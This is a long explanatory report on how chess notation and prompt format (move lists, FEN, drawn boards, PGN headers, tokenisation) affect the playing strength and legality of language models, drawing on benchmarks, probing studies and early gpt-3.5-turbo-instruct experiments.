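# How prompt format changes the chess strength of language models

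## How a chess game is put to a language model in text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a word or a fragment of a word at a time. It can play chess if someone writes down the state of the game, sends it that text (the prompt) and reads a move from the reply. A second program, the harness, usually does this. It also checks the move against the rules, passes it to the opponent and decides what happens after an illegal one. Experimenters have written prompts as bare lists of moves, one-line codes for a position, drawn boards and plain English, with or without advice, examples and help avoiding illegal moves. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites work going back to 2023 in which the notation and structure of the prompt changed results substantially.

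### One position in five forms

Take a game three half-moves old. White has advanced the king's pawn two squares, Black has done the same, and White has brought a knight from g1 to f3. (Letters a to h name the columns, or files, from White's left; numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, or ranks, from White's side.) In Portable Game Notation, or PGN, the record reads:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

Members of an internet newsgroup drew up PGN in the early 1990s as a common file format for chess programs. Edwards (1994) coordinated the standard, *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide*. PGN records moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN), which gives the piece and its destination, so the reader has to work out the starting square. `Nf3` is enough here because only one white knight can reach f3. Where two pieces of the same kind could make the move, SAN adds a letter. The sample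 game in the standard, a 1992 draw between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, opens with the same three half-moves, and Black's tenth move is `Nbd7` because the knights on b8 and f6 could both go to d7.

UCI notation takes its name from the Universal Chess Interface, through which chess engines (programs that calculate moves) exchange them. It gives the start and end squares and omits the piece:

```
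e2e4 e7e5 g1f3
```

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a set of 3,500 chess questions for language models, uses UCI for moves because a UCI string identifies a move without reference to the board. In SAN, the spelling of the same move can vary with the position, through extra letters or a plus sign for check, which makes exact-match scoring awkward.

Both lists record every move but not the resulting position of the pieces. To find out what stands on e5, a reader has to start from the initial position and play through the moves. This is trivial after three half-moves, but by move 40 it takes about eighty updates without a mistake. Wen and colleagues treat this as a separate skill. Some of their questions give a starting position and up to fifteen half-moves, and the answer is the resulting position.

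Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, works the other way round and encodes only the current position:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The line has six fields, with a space between each.

- Piece placement runs from rank 8 down to rank 1, and from file a to file h within each rank. Capitals stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's, and a digit counts empty squares. So `4p3` means four empty squares, a black pawn on e5 and three more empty squares, and the `1` in `RNBQKB1R` is the gap that the knight left on g1.
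- The side to move is `b`, Black.
- Castling rights are `KQkq`: each side may still castle in either direction later on, although pieces stand in the way at the moment.
- The en passant square is `-`. After a two-square pawn advance this field names the square that the pawn skipped, so one half-move earlier it was `e6`.
- The halfmove clock, `1`, counts half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. The fifty-move draw rule needs it.
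- The fullmove number, `2`, goes up after each move by Black.

A FEN does not record the moves that led to a position. The sequences 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 and 1. Nf3 e5 2. e4 put every piece on the same square, and their FENs differ only in two fields that depend on the last move (the second sequence gives an en passant square of `e3` and a clock of `0`). A FEN also doesn't show whether the position has already occurred twice, which is needed to identify a draw by repetition.

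A drawn board spreads the first FEN field over 64 cells:

```
8  r n b q k b n r
7  p p p p . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . p . . .
4  . . . . P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P P . P P P
1  R N B Q K B . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

A board diagram shows every empty square individually, so there are no runs of empty squares to count as there are in FEN, but it omits FEN's other five fields unless the prompt adds them in words. A person looking at the diagram can see the two pawns facing each other on the e-file, but a language model receives it as one long string with line breaks, in which the square directly above another appears a fixed number of characters earlier.

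The same position as an English sentence:

> It is Black's turn on move 2. White has a king on e1, a queen on d1, rooks on a1 and h1, bishops on c1 and f1, knights on b1 and f3, and pawns on a2, b2, c2, d2, e4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on e8, a queen on d8, rooks on a8 and h8, bishops on c8 and f8, knights on b8 and g8, and pawns on a7, b7, c7, d7, e5, f7, g7 and h7. Each side has the right to castle kingside and queenside. There is no en passant square, and the halfmove clock is 1.

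In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a template to turn FEN strings into descriptions of this kind, which kept all the information in the FEN. Chess writers usually give less detail. For example, "White has developed a knight and attacks the e5 pawn" is true of this position and many others, which is why Hu and colleagues call ordinary prose ambiguous and lossy.

### The rest of the prompt

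A PGN file normally begins with a header, a block of tagged lines above the moves. Seven tags are standard (event, site, date, round, the two players and the result), and optional ones add such things as the players' ratings. An experimenter can put a header into the prompt too:

```
[White "Fischer, Robert J."]
[Black "Spassky, Boris V."]
[Result "*"]
```

The asterisk marks an unfinished game. A header changes the kind of document the model has to continue, though it doesn't affect which moves are legal or good. Some experimenters name strong players in the header, hoping the model will produce strong moves.

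The baseline prompt of Lesort and colleagues has no header but includes most of the other parts. It opens with a system message, which sets the terms before the user's request. This message describes three inputs (the FEN, the side to move and a list of all legal moves in UCI notation) and one output, a single move in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields that a program can read. The prompt then gives the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move," followed by the position and the list of moves, and ends with a reminder to answer in JSON.

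Each of these parts can vary. An instruction may assign a persona, such as a grandmaster, or give chess advice, such as to look at checks and captures first. The prompt may also include few-shot examples, which are sample positions with their correct answers, before the real question.

The legal-move list may be more than a neutral convenience. In the position above it would have 29 entries, and the model would only have to pick one instead of producing a legal move itself. The entries also give information about the board. For example, `d8h4` is on the list only because the diagonal from Black's queen to h4 is open.

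The answer format has its own cost. Lesort and colleagues score a reply that breaks the JSON format as wrong, whatever move it contains.

The prompt can also be a single message or a growing conversation. In a conversation, the harness may send only the opponent's latest move, so the earlier moves are spread across earlier messages. Alternatively, the harness may start afresh each turn and send the current position with no record of the earlier moves. Lesort and colleagues do this even when their models play on from opening positions. Each call contains the prompt, the current FEN, the side to move and the legal moves.

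This report distinguishes *move resending* from *move replay*. In move resending, the user or the harness puts the full move list into the prompt at every turn, so the model receives `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3` and answers `Nc6`. In move replay, which some authors call regurgitation, the model writes out the earlier moves before adding its own, so it answers `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6` and the harness keeps only the last move. The information is the same, but under replay the new move directly follows a game record in the model's own output, while under resending it begins a reply to a message. Replay also carries the risk that the model will miscopy a move and continue a different game.

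### Completion, chat and reasoning models

A completion model continues the text it is given, without a chat format. Given the three half-moves above, it produces a likely continuation, which in a game record is Black's reply. How well it plays may therefore depend on how often each notation occurred in its training text.

A chat model has been further trained to answer messages, and it receives every prompt inside a conversation format. The same PGN reaches it as a user's message, and the model may comment on the opening instead of playing a move. Experimenters do not always control or know the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues point out that a provider can add undisclosed system prompts, filters or post-processing.

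A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. It can use that space to redraw the board or convert one notation into another, so in principle the original format should affect it less. The working can be very long. In a preliminary test by Hu and colleagues, the reasoning variant of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast used 33,107 tokens (the units in which models process text) to reach a 123-token answer.

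Reasoning is often a setting that can be switched on or off. In the main tests of that study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered directly because the requests did not switch reasoning on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned because the requests did not switch it off. In 144 calls, Gemini reached the limit of 8,000 output tokens and returned no answer. A ranking that lists only model names can hide both the reasoning settings and the missing answers.

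### Four measures

The *share of illegal moves* is the fraction of a model's attempts that break the rules of chess. Many harnesses also count replies they cannot read, so the figure mixes chess errors with formatting errors. This probably helps explain why eight models in the study by Lesort and colleagues had illegal shares of 0.2% to 9.0% even when given a list of every legal move. A ninth system scored zero because it could only choose from the list. The measure also doesn't show how good the legal moves are. Qwen3.8 27B made no illegal attempts in 275 under its baseline prompt but was checkmated in 14 of 30 short games.

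*Regret* is how much worse the chosen move is than the best one an engine can find, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). If the engine puts a position at +30 for the player after the best move and at −70 after the move played, the regret is 100. Engines score mates as huge numbers, so missed mates can distort the mean. Lesort and colleagues note that a missed mate can add 200,000 centipawns to the regret, while a queen is worth about 900. On their longer puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a mean regret of 19,117 and a median of 30, so medians are safer. In games, experimenters usually compute regret over accepted moves only, which leaves out every turn on which the model failed to produce a legal move.

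*Puzzle accuracy* is the share of puzzles a model solves. A puzzle is a position with one clearly best move or sequence of moves. Lesort and colleagues require the model to find every move of the solution, up to five, with a separate query for each, while Wen and colleagues score only the first move. A model that finds each move 60% of the time, independently, would solve about 8% of five-move puzzles under the stricter rule and 60% under the other. Puzzle accuracy doesn't measure play in quiet positions, where there is no winning tactic and several moves are about equally good.

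*Game score* counts a win as one point and a draw as half a point. A score against opponents of known strength can be converted into an Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, so a player rated 200 points below the opponent should take about 24% of the points. Neither measure shows the reason for a result. Depending on the harness, a loss after blundering a queen and a forfeit for an illegal move can be scored the same.

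Puzzles also have ratings, which are easy to mistake for Elo ratings. The chess site Lichess rates each puzzle as an opponent that wins whenever a user fails to solve it. In tests by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved about half of the puzzles rated near 1980, but this does not make it a 1980-rated player. The ratings are based on human results, and the models' success fell more slowly as ratings rose than the Elo model implies. Each extra 200 points multiplied their odds of solving a puzzle by 0.72 for short puzzles and 0.45 for long ones, compared with 0.32 under the Elo model.

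### What a gap between formats measures

Suppose the same model, on the same game, scores higher with a move list than with a FEN. What did the test measure?

How to interpret a difference in a model's results between two prompts depends partly on whether the prompts carried the same information. Hu and colleagues borrow a method from software testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. Their prose descriptions contain everything in the FEN, so missing information cannot explain why a model evaluates the two differently. Either the wording affected the evaluation or the model varies from one call to the next, and they cannot tell which because they ran each input only once. In most chess comparisons, the prompts differ in information as well as wording. A move list adds the game's history but leaves the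 model to work out the current position, and a list of legal moves saves the model from working out which moves are legal.

How to interpret a score also depends on its purpose. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for everything done to get a model to show an ability it has, including the choice of prompt format. When the goal is to measure ability, a low score under one format is weak evidence that the model plays badly, because it may have misread the position. A high score under any format is stronger evidence of ability, provided the prompt did not supply the chess analysis. For someone who will only use the model with one fixed prompt, the score under that prompt matters even if it is low.

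## What training data and model internals say about format

If prompts work best in the notations that were common in a model's training text, counting each notation in that text should help predict which prompts will do well. Developers seldom release such counts, though OpenAI has disclosed a small part of this information for GPT-4.

### Chess in the training text

In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper about training strong models on the answers of weaker ones, OpenAI's researchers wrote that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. They also tested models of the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles. To follow the pretraining format, they replaced each puzzle position with the moves that led to it. One of their sample prompts begins:

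```
1. d4 1... Nf6 2. Nf3 2... d5
```

The move number appears again before each black move, where most PGN files would have `1. d4 Nf6 2. Nf3 d5`.

So GPT-4 was trained to continue SAN move lists from fairly strong games, which makes a move list a sensible way to prompt it for a move. The disclosure doesn't give the number of games or mention FEN or UCI notation.

The appendix also doesn't mention whether the training games kept their PGN headers. A PGN file stores the players' ratings in its header, so whoever applied the 1800 cut-off probably had the headers, but the sample prompts start at move 1. If the headers stayed in the training text, GPT-4 could have learned to associate high ratings with strong moves. If OpenAI removed them, GPT-4 could have learned this only from PGN files elsewhere in the data.

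*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) used the disclosure to explain why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess by then. This is plausible, but Willison had no comparable information about other developers' data. Exposure to chess data also doesn't explain the differences between OpenAI's own models very well. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) reported that GPT-4 could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat him and made no illegal moves in a few thousand. The disclosure covers GPT-4, the weaker player. Perhaps gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's data contained even more chess, or the chat format made GPT-4 play worse.

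Researchers have only guesses about the other notations. Wen and colleagues think that models have "almost certainly" seen FEN, PGN and UCI, because all three are widespread in online databases and forums. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) conjectures that SAN was far more frequent than UCI in training data. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) agreed that SAN may be more common but chose UCI for their model, because the finer rules of SAN could cause avoidable errors. A model may therefore make fewer errors in a notation it has seen less often.

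### Signs of skill in the game record

Training on game records teaches a model to predict the move the players made, whether it was good or bad. Carlini gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a game in which White brings out the king on move two, a joke opening called the Bongcloud. The header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and rated them 2900 and 2800, but the model still replied by bringing out Black's king, one of the worst moves possible. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not serious and that their opponents often respond the same way.

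He then ran a more systematic test, using a program to construct legal but absurd games that ended in the same positions as real ones. The model did only about half as well on puzzles when they came after an absurd game, whereas an engine given the position would have played the same in both cases.

Carlini offers two explanations. The absurd moves may have made the game look like one between weak players, in which case weak moves were the right prediction. Or they may have disrupted the model's internal record of where the pieces stood.

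Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied two models small enough to inspect internally, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. He trained them from scratch only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games, written as PGN moves without headers. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the lowest level of the Stockfish engine, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo.

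To find out whether the models represented the board, he used linear probes. Each layer of the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called activations, and in these models there are 512 of them. A linear probe multiplies the activations by a table of weights and converts the results into probabilities:

```
P = softmax(A × W)
```

Here `A` is the 512 activations and `W` is a 512 by 13 table, with 13 columns because a square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece on either side. Karvonen trained a separate probe for each square and each layer. A calculation this simple can't work out a position from the moves, so if a probe can identify the pieces, the network has already done most of the computation needed to locate them.

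The best probes for the larger model correctly identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time. On a network with random weights, accuracy was still 74.7%, presumably because many squares are easy to guess without following the game.

Karvonen also trained probes to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probes were right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The model had no header, so it must have picked up the players' strength from their moves.

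A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Karvonen changed the activations to see whether the model's moves changed. In one test, he subtracted the signal for a piece the model was about to move, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The larger model's next move was then legal on a board without that piece 92.0% of the time, compared with 40.5% without the subtraction, when the illegal moves were usually moves of the missing piece.

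For skill, he averaged the model's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. The difference between the two averages is a "skill vector", which he added to or subtracted from the model's activations as it played. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives game scores against the lowest level of Stockfish over 5,000 games.

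| Model and start | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the vector made the models play very badly, even though Karvonen kept the changes small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal. So a model that is able to play well can follow the rules and still play badly because of its internal estimate of the players' skill.

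Adding the vector did little in normal games. Karvonen suggests this is because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above what the models could manage. The vector helped a lot in games that started with random moves, where the larger model recovered about half the difference between its random-start and normal-start scores. Karvonen's skill probe also classified 99.4% of 4,000 random-start games as low-skill, which fits Carlini's first explanation. Carlini's second explanation could account for the rest of the difference, and so could the positions being harder for the model.

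It is unclear how much of this carries over to a general model. Karvonen's models were trained only on chess games in one notation, and every game helped them learn to estimate skill. A general model learns chess alongside everything else and may have seen too few games to develop such an estimate. A chat model has also been trained further for something other than continuing documents. Karvonen also changed activations directly. Naming a strong player in a header might change them in the same way, or hardly at all.

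### Working out where a piece stands

Even a model with plenty of practice in every notation would have different work to do in each. Take this game in UCI notation:

```
e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6
```

To continue with a move that starts on f1, a model has to infer which piece is there, because the text doesn't state it.

1. At the start of every game, f1 holds a white bishop.
2. A later move could have changed that, so the model has to check all six for one that starts or ends on f1. None does.
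3. Castling needs a separate check. White's `e1g1` also moves a rook from h1 to f1, but neither square appears in the notation.
4. The bishop is still there, so the model now has to check its diagonals. The first move cleared e2, and nothing has moved from g2.

The bishop can therefore go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used this prompt, with `f1` at the end, to test how well a model tracks the board. An answer of g1 suggests the model hasn't identified the piece as a bishop, and g2 suggests it has missed the pawn there.

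In SAN the same game is `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6`. The model also has to infer the square each piece moved from, for example that the knight on f3 came from g1, which is now empty.

The FEN for the position is:

```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4
```

To find f1, the model goes to the last of the eight groups and counts from the a-file. The sixth square is `B`, a white bishop. This takes the same amount of work on move 4 as on move 40. Checking e2 is slightly harder, because the model has to add up the squares in the previous group, `PPP2PPP`. The first three pawns take up a2 to c2, and the `2` covers d2 and e2, so e2 is empty. The fifth character in that group is the pawn on f2, so a model that matched characters to squares by position, without doing the addition, would wrongly place a pawn on e2, in the bishop's way.

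Probes of chess-trained models show that reconstructing the board from moves takes several layers. Karvonen's 8-layer model represented the board most accurately at layer 6, and the 16-layer model needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), features from the first layer of a chess model were almost useless for finding pieces that had left their starting squares, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The place in the text where the board is read also matters. The researchers read it at each full stop in the PGN because the knight's location is unclear halfway through a move such as `Nf3`. The probes in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which read the board at the end of each UCI move, matched Karvonen's accuracy and sometimes beat it.

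Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, describe the extra work of reading PGN as a composition of two functions, an intuition they don't formally prove. A model that reads FEN has to learn a function from positions to moves, while a model that reads PGN must first learn another from move lists to positions. In their experiment, a small model trained on FEN found Stockfish's preferred move in over 60% of positions, compared with 40% for a model of the same size trained on PGN.

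But the two models differed in more than notation. The FEN model learned from positions labelled with Stockfish's best move, while the PGN model learned from games between Stockfish and engines of varying strength. The FEN model could also attend to the whole input, while the PGN model could attend only backwards. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment is consistent with move lists being harder, but it can't show how much harder.

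In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) provide better evidence on move lists. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full position after every move. They counted a position as correct only if all 75 labels (64 squares plus details such as castling rights and move counters) were right. They compared the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with three recurrent designs. A recurrent network updates a running summary after each move, while a transformer looks back over the earlier moves each time. At about 3 million and 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks did far better.

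On human games, the differences between the designs had largely disappeared by about 18 million parameters. On games of random legal moves of the same lengths, Walker and Lyons still found differences at about 43 million parameters. Random games lack the familiar openings and common arrangements of pieces that often let a network get the position right in human games without tracking every move. Carlini's absurd games would have lacked them too, which makes his second explanation more believable. A test on ordinary openings may therefore understate the disadvantage of a move list.

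General language models have had trouble with the same task. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested LLaMA, RedPajama and other models, all now old, on turning move lists into FEN. Tracking the whole board was harder than tracking one piece. Reading a FEN seems to be much easier. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a reasoning model from the Doubao series correctly identified most of the pieces in FEN positions. They still played poorly, so misreading the position can't fully explain the bad moves.

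### How tokenisers divide chess text

Karvonen's models read characters, but most language models read tokens. A program called a tokeniser first divides the text into tokens, and a common string of characters usually becomes a single token. The model receives each token as a number, which doesn't show the token's letters.

*Practical consequences of tokenization details* (Cook, 2025) shows that ChatGPT's tokeniser joins a space to the word that follows it, so "world" gets one number at the start of a text and another after a space. In a move list, the space before `e4` likewise belongs to the same token as the `e`.

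In 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested several models on chess and noticed that open models played "much, much worse" if the prompt ended with a space after `2.` than if it stopped at the full stop. Cook quotes the passage and agrees with Dynomight that tokenization is probably the cause. If the prompt ends at `2.`, the model can produce a space and the start of a move as one token, as in its training text. If the prompt already includes the space, the space becomes a separate token and the next token has to start the move without one, which the model has rarely seen.

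The observation is informal, and Dynomight gave no figures for it in that passage. But a space contains no chess information, so this is a purer example of a format effect than any comparison between FEN and PGN.

Leaving out the space can also cause errors. Carlini normally ended his prompts without a space. In one game his opponent castled kingside, so the prompt ended with `30. O-O`, and the model continued with `-O`, which turned the move into `O-O-O`, or queenside castling. Carlini fixed this by adding a space in this one case. Chat models are probably less prone to both problems, because the conversation format separates the user's text from the start of the reply.

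Tokenisers also divide positions unevenly. In their appendix, Dionisopoulos and colleagues show how the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, an open model, splits a FEN. With bars between the tokens, the last two rows of their example are:

```
/ | PPP | 3 | PP | /R | 4 | RK | 1
```

The pawns on a2, b2 and c2 form one token, and the pawns on g2 and h2 form another. One slash that starts a row is its own token, while another is joined to a rook. To find the king on g1, the model must have learned that `/R` accounts for one square and `RK` for two. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) suggests that tokenisers may turn familiar FENs into familiar tokens and break unusual ones into fragments. This could partly explain why models do worse on unusual positions, but the study did not test it.

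Putting spaces between the characters of a FEN stops the merging but creates a new inconsistency, since a space and a digit take two tokens while a space and a letter take one. A drawn board avoids this, and Dionisopoulos and colleagues chose one for training, but late in the project they found a flaw in it too. When a row ends with an empty square, the dot and the line break form one token, but when it ends with a pawn, the letter and the line break form two. As a result, a square and the one above it are always the same number of characters apart, but not always the same number of tokens. The tokenisers of the Qwen 2 and 3 and Llama 3 and 4 series all do this, and adding a space before each line break fixes it.

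It is harder to say how much this matters, but the strongest evidence comes from training. Junkin and Nathanson could not get Llama or Pythia models to learn from FEN with their standard tokenisers, which merged strings such as `pk`. Training worked once they split the text into single characters and wrote out each empty square separately. They made both changes together, so either one may have been enough. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess-only model with a similar input, which uses a dot for each empty square and always represents the board in 64 characters.

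The evidence is weaker for prompting a finished model. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tried plain FEN, spaced FEN and the drawn board on Qwen2.5 before any chess training, and the scores were similar. They picked the drawn board after reading the model's answers. But only 8% of the untrained model's moves were legal in their test of free move choice, and a real difference between formats would be hard to see at that level.

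## Games played under headers naming strong players

Karvonen's small models estimated the players' skill from the moves. A PGN header gives names and ratings directly, so naming grandmasters there might make a model play stronger moves. In September 2023, several people played chess this way with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model OpenAI released that month. It played much better than OpenAI's chat models, and some observers attributed this partly to the famous names. Later researchers have added little on whether the names helped.

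### From header to move

Carlini used a header with the four tags below and a fifth that recorded a draw. White's first move follows them:

```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

The prompt looks like the start of a game record, and the model continues it. The prompt contains no request to play chess and no description of the board.

1. The harness sends the header and all the moves so far, stopping where the next move should begin.
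2. The model generates a few tokens. In this example it produced `e5`.
3. The harness takes the first move from that text, checks it and adds it to the record.
4. After the opponent's reply, the harness adds that move too and sends the whole text again.

This prompt resends the earlier moves without a conversation format, so the new move directly follows them, as it would in a PGN file.

The experimenter also sets a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Limiting the output length also helps, because a completion model will otherwise go on to write the opponent's moves.

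Carlini wrote that the names and high ratings do not matter much, but he ran no ablation. He also used more than one version of the header. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) notes that his released code makes Carlsen White and Kasparov Black, and omits the game result.

### Slatton's change of model and prompt

Slatton (2023) first tried to build a chess bot with GPT-4, expecting it to reach about 1000 Elo. He gave the model long instructions and descriptions of the board, and had it reason before answering. The bot still lost badly to an engine that looked only one half-move ahead.

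On 18 September he reported much better results with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and a PGN-style prompt that imitated a grandmaster game. He credited the prompt style to another user, and his thread includes the advice to "stay close to a pure list of moves." The model beat Stockfish at level 4, which he put at 1700 Elo, and lost respectably to level 5, which he put at 2000. The model never attempted an illegal move.

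Slatton estimated the model's strength at around 1800 Elo. He entered Stockfish's moves by hand, so his estimate did not come from a large sample. Another user, whose results appear in the same thread, automated 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4 and got the same figure. In those games, 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

Slatton concluded that chat training caused GPT-4's failure. However, he had changed the model and the prompt format at the same time. The new model may have been better at chess under any prompt, or GPT-4 may have had an ability that long prompts did not bring out. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing each model with each prompt, for a total of four tests.

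He also noticed that when the model lost to stronger levels of Stockfish, it could still predict the engine's replies to its blunders. He guessed that a small amount of search would raise it above 2000. If he was right, even the successful prompt did not bring out everything the model had learned.

### What the model was imitating

Carlini connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess, where anyone could play it. He found that it still played well in positions that had never occurred online, so it was not just repeating games from memory. He also tested it on Lichess puzzles. Lichess supplies these as FENs, but he believed the model played well only when given the full game text, so he looked up the games the puzzles came from and supplied the moves. The model solved one puzzle rated 2600 but failed another in which it only had to push a pawn.

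Carlini suggests that most games people post online are high quality, so the likely next move is usually a good one. If so, the model will play good moves by default, and a header naming strong players will help less.

The model gave its joke reply to the Bongcloud, described earlier, under the header naming Kasparov and Carlsen. The moves on the board probably influenced that reply more than the names did, but the example is weaker evidence for this than it seems. As Carlini mentions, Carlsen and another leading grandmaster, Hikaru Nakamura, once played the double Bongcloud against each other. A model could therefore reasonably predict the joke from both the opening moves and Carlsen's name.

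Carlini's comparison of real and absurd games is better evidence that earlier moves affect how well a model plays, because it does not depend on one famous opening.

### Acher's 878 games

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran a much larger test on a budget of $100. The main opponent was Stockfish 16, at skill levels he estimated at about 1300 to 2000 Elo. He also used an opponent that played random legal moves, and he started some games with ten random moves.

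His 17-line header for completion models described an invented world championship game between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. It gave both players grandmaster titles and recorded a win for White.

The same header did not work with chat models. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo replied with explanations, or with moves that the harness could not parse. Acher therefore wrote a system message telling the model that it was a top international grandmaster in a serious game, then sent each move as a separate message. The table gives the results against Stockfish. An "illegal output" includes text that is not a chess move.

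| Model | Prompt | Games with an illegal output | Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (completion) | PGN header and moves | 70 of 439 | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 (completion) | PGN header and moves | 51 of 52 | none |
| GPT-4 (chat) | grandmaster system message, a move per message | 30 of 94 | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | grandmaster system message, a move per message | 28 of 30 | none |

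Acher counted every game with an illegal output as a loss, so gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points from 439 games, or 32%. He estimated its rating with the method of the international chess federation, FIDE, which starts from the opponents' average rating and adjusts it for the score. A score of 32% puts a player about 130 rating points below that average.

The 1696 rating combines results from two temperatures. The rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8, a difference of over 200 points from a setting that might be left out when a rating is published. Acher's final estimate was 1750, plus or minus 50.

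Most of the illegal outputs were not chess errors. In 49 of the 70 games with illegal outputs, the model wrote `1-0`, which is how a PGN file records a win for White. It was playing Black in 48 of these, and Acher found that White had a forced mate or a large advantage in 44 of the 48. He thinks the model was ending the text the way a game record ends, and that its assessment of the positions was usually accurate. In other games the model began a comment, or promoted a pawn without naming the new piece. Excluding all these cases, about 1.4% of games contained an illegal move.

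The result line may have contributed to the early endings. Acher's header recorded a win for White, and he mentions no other version for games in which the model had Black, so the header implied that the model would lose those games. The model may also have written `1-0` because its position was lost, and nobody has separated the two effects. If the result line weakened the model's play with Black, the effect was small. The model's rating over all games was 1715 with White and 1671 with Black, and the advantage of moving first could explain the 44-point difference.

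GPT-4's illegal outputs against Stockfish were different, because nearly all were real chess moves that the position did not allow. GPT-4 did badly even though Acher's program fixed its incomplete promotions, which he did not do for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

These games partly fill the gaps left by Slatton's comparison. The older completion model, text-davinci-003, could hardly finish a game when given a PGN prompt, so the format doesn't help a model that lacks the underlying ability. Acher also tried more direct instructions on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, like "You play a chess game", and found them less effective. He gives no figures, but this is the only direct sign in these early tests that the format mattered for the model that could play.

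Acher attributes GPT-4's weaker play mainly to chat training, but his results are weaker evidence for this than he claims. He calls them the first solid evidence that chat training makes GPT models worse at chess, though he acknowledges that GPT-4 and the completion model may have had different training data and that a better prompt might exist. GPT-4 also never played under the kind of prompt that suited the completion model, because it would not simply continue the game record.

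After ten random moves, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games, so it must still have tracked the board fairly accurately. This is some evidence against the idea that strange moves, like those in Carlini's absurd games, confuse the model about where the pieces are. Acher could not rate the model's strength in the 73 games with random openings, because the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage.

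### Changing the names and ratings

A proper test of the header would change only the names, the ratings or the result line, keep the model, the opponents and the rest of the prompt fixed, and measure playing strength. None of the published experiments described here does this, though Acher's test of a second header comes closest to measuring the effect on strength.

This version had nine lines and described a tournament in Rennes, France. The players were "MVL, Magnus", rated 2737, and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2612, which combine the names of real grandmasters. Acher used it only at temperature 0, with the following results.

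| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct against Stockfish, temperature 0 | Original header | Altered header |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, all games | 1742 | 1752 |
| Elo, only games without an illegal output | 1789 | 1808 |
| Games with an illegal output | 22 of 239 | 19 of 99 |

The ratings give limited support to Acher's conclusion that no header is magic. A rough calculation from the number of games puts the margin of error on the ten-point difference at about 80 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. The larger problem is that both headers describe very strong players and record a win for White. The model evidently did not need Carlsen's exact name and rating, but the test does not show how it would play with a header for two players rated 1200, or with no header.

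The last row of the table is calculated from Acher's totals, though he did not make this comparison. He pooled both temperatures when he compared the headers and found no significant effect on legality. At temperature 0 alone, illegal outputs were about twice as common under the altered header (19% against 9%), which is unlikely to be chance. But in 16 of the 19 cases the model wrote `1-0`, so the difference may only mean that it played Black more often in those games.

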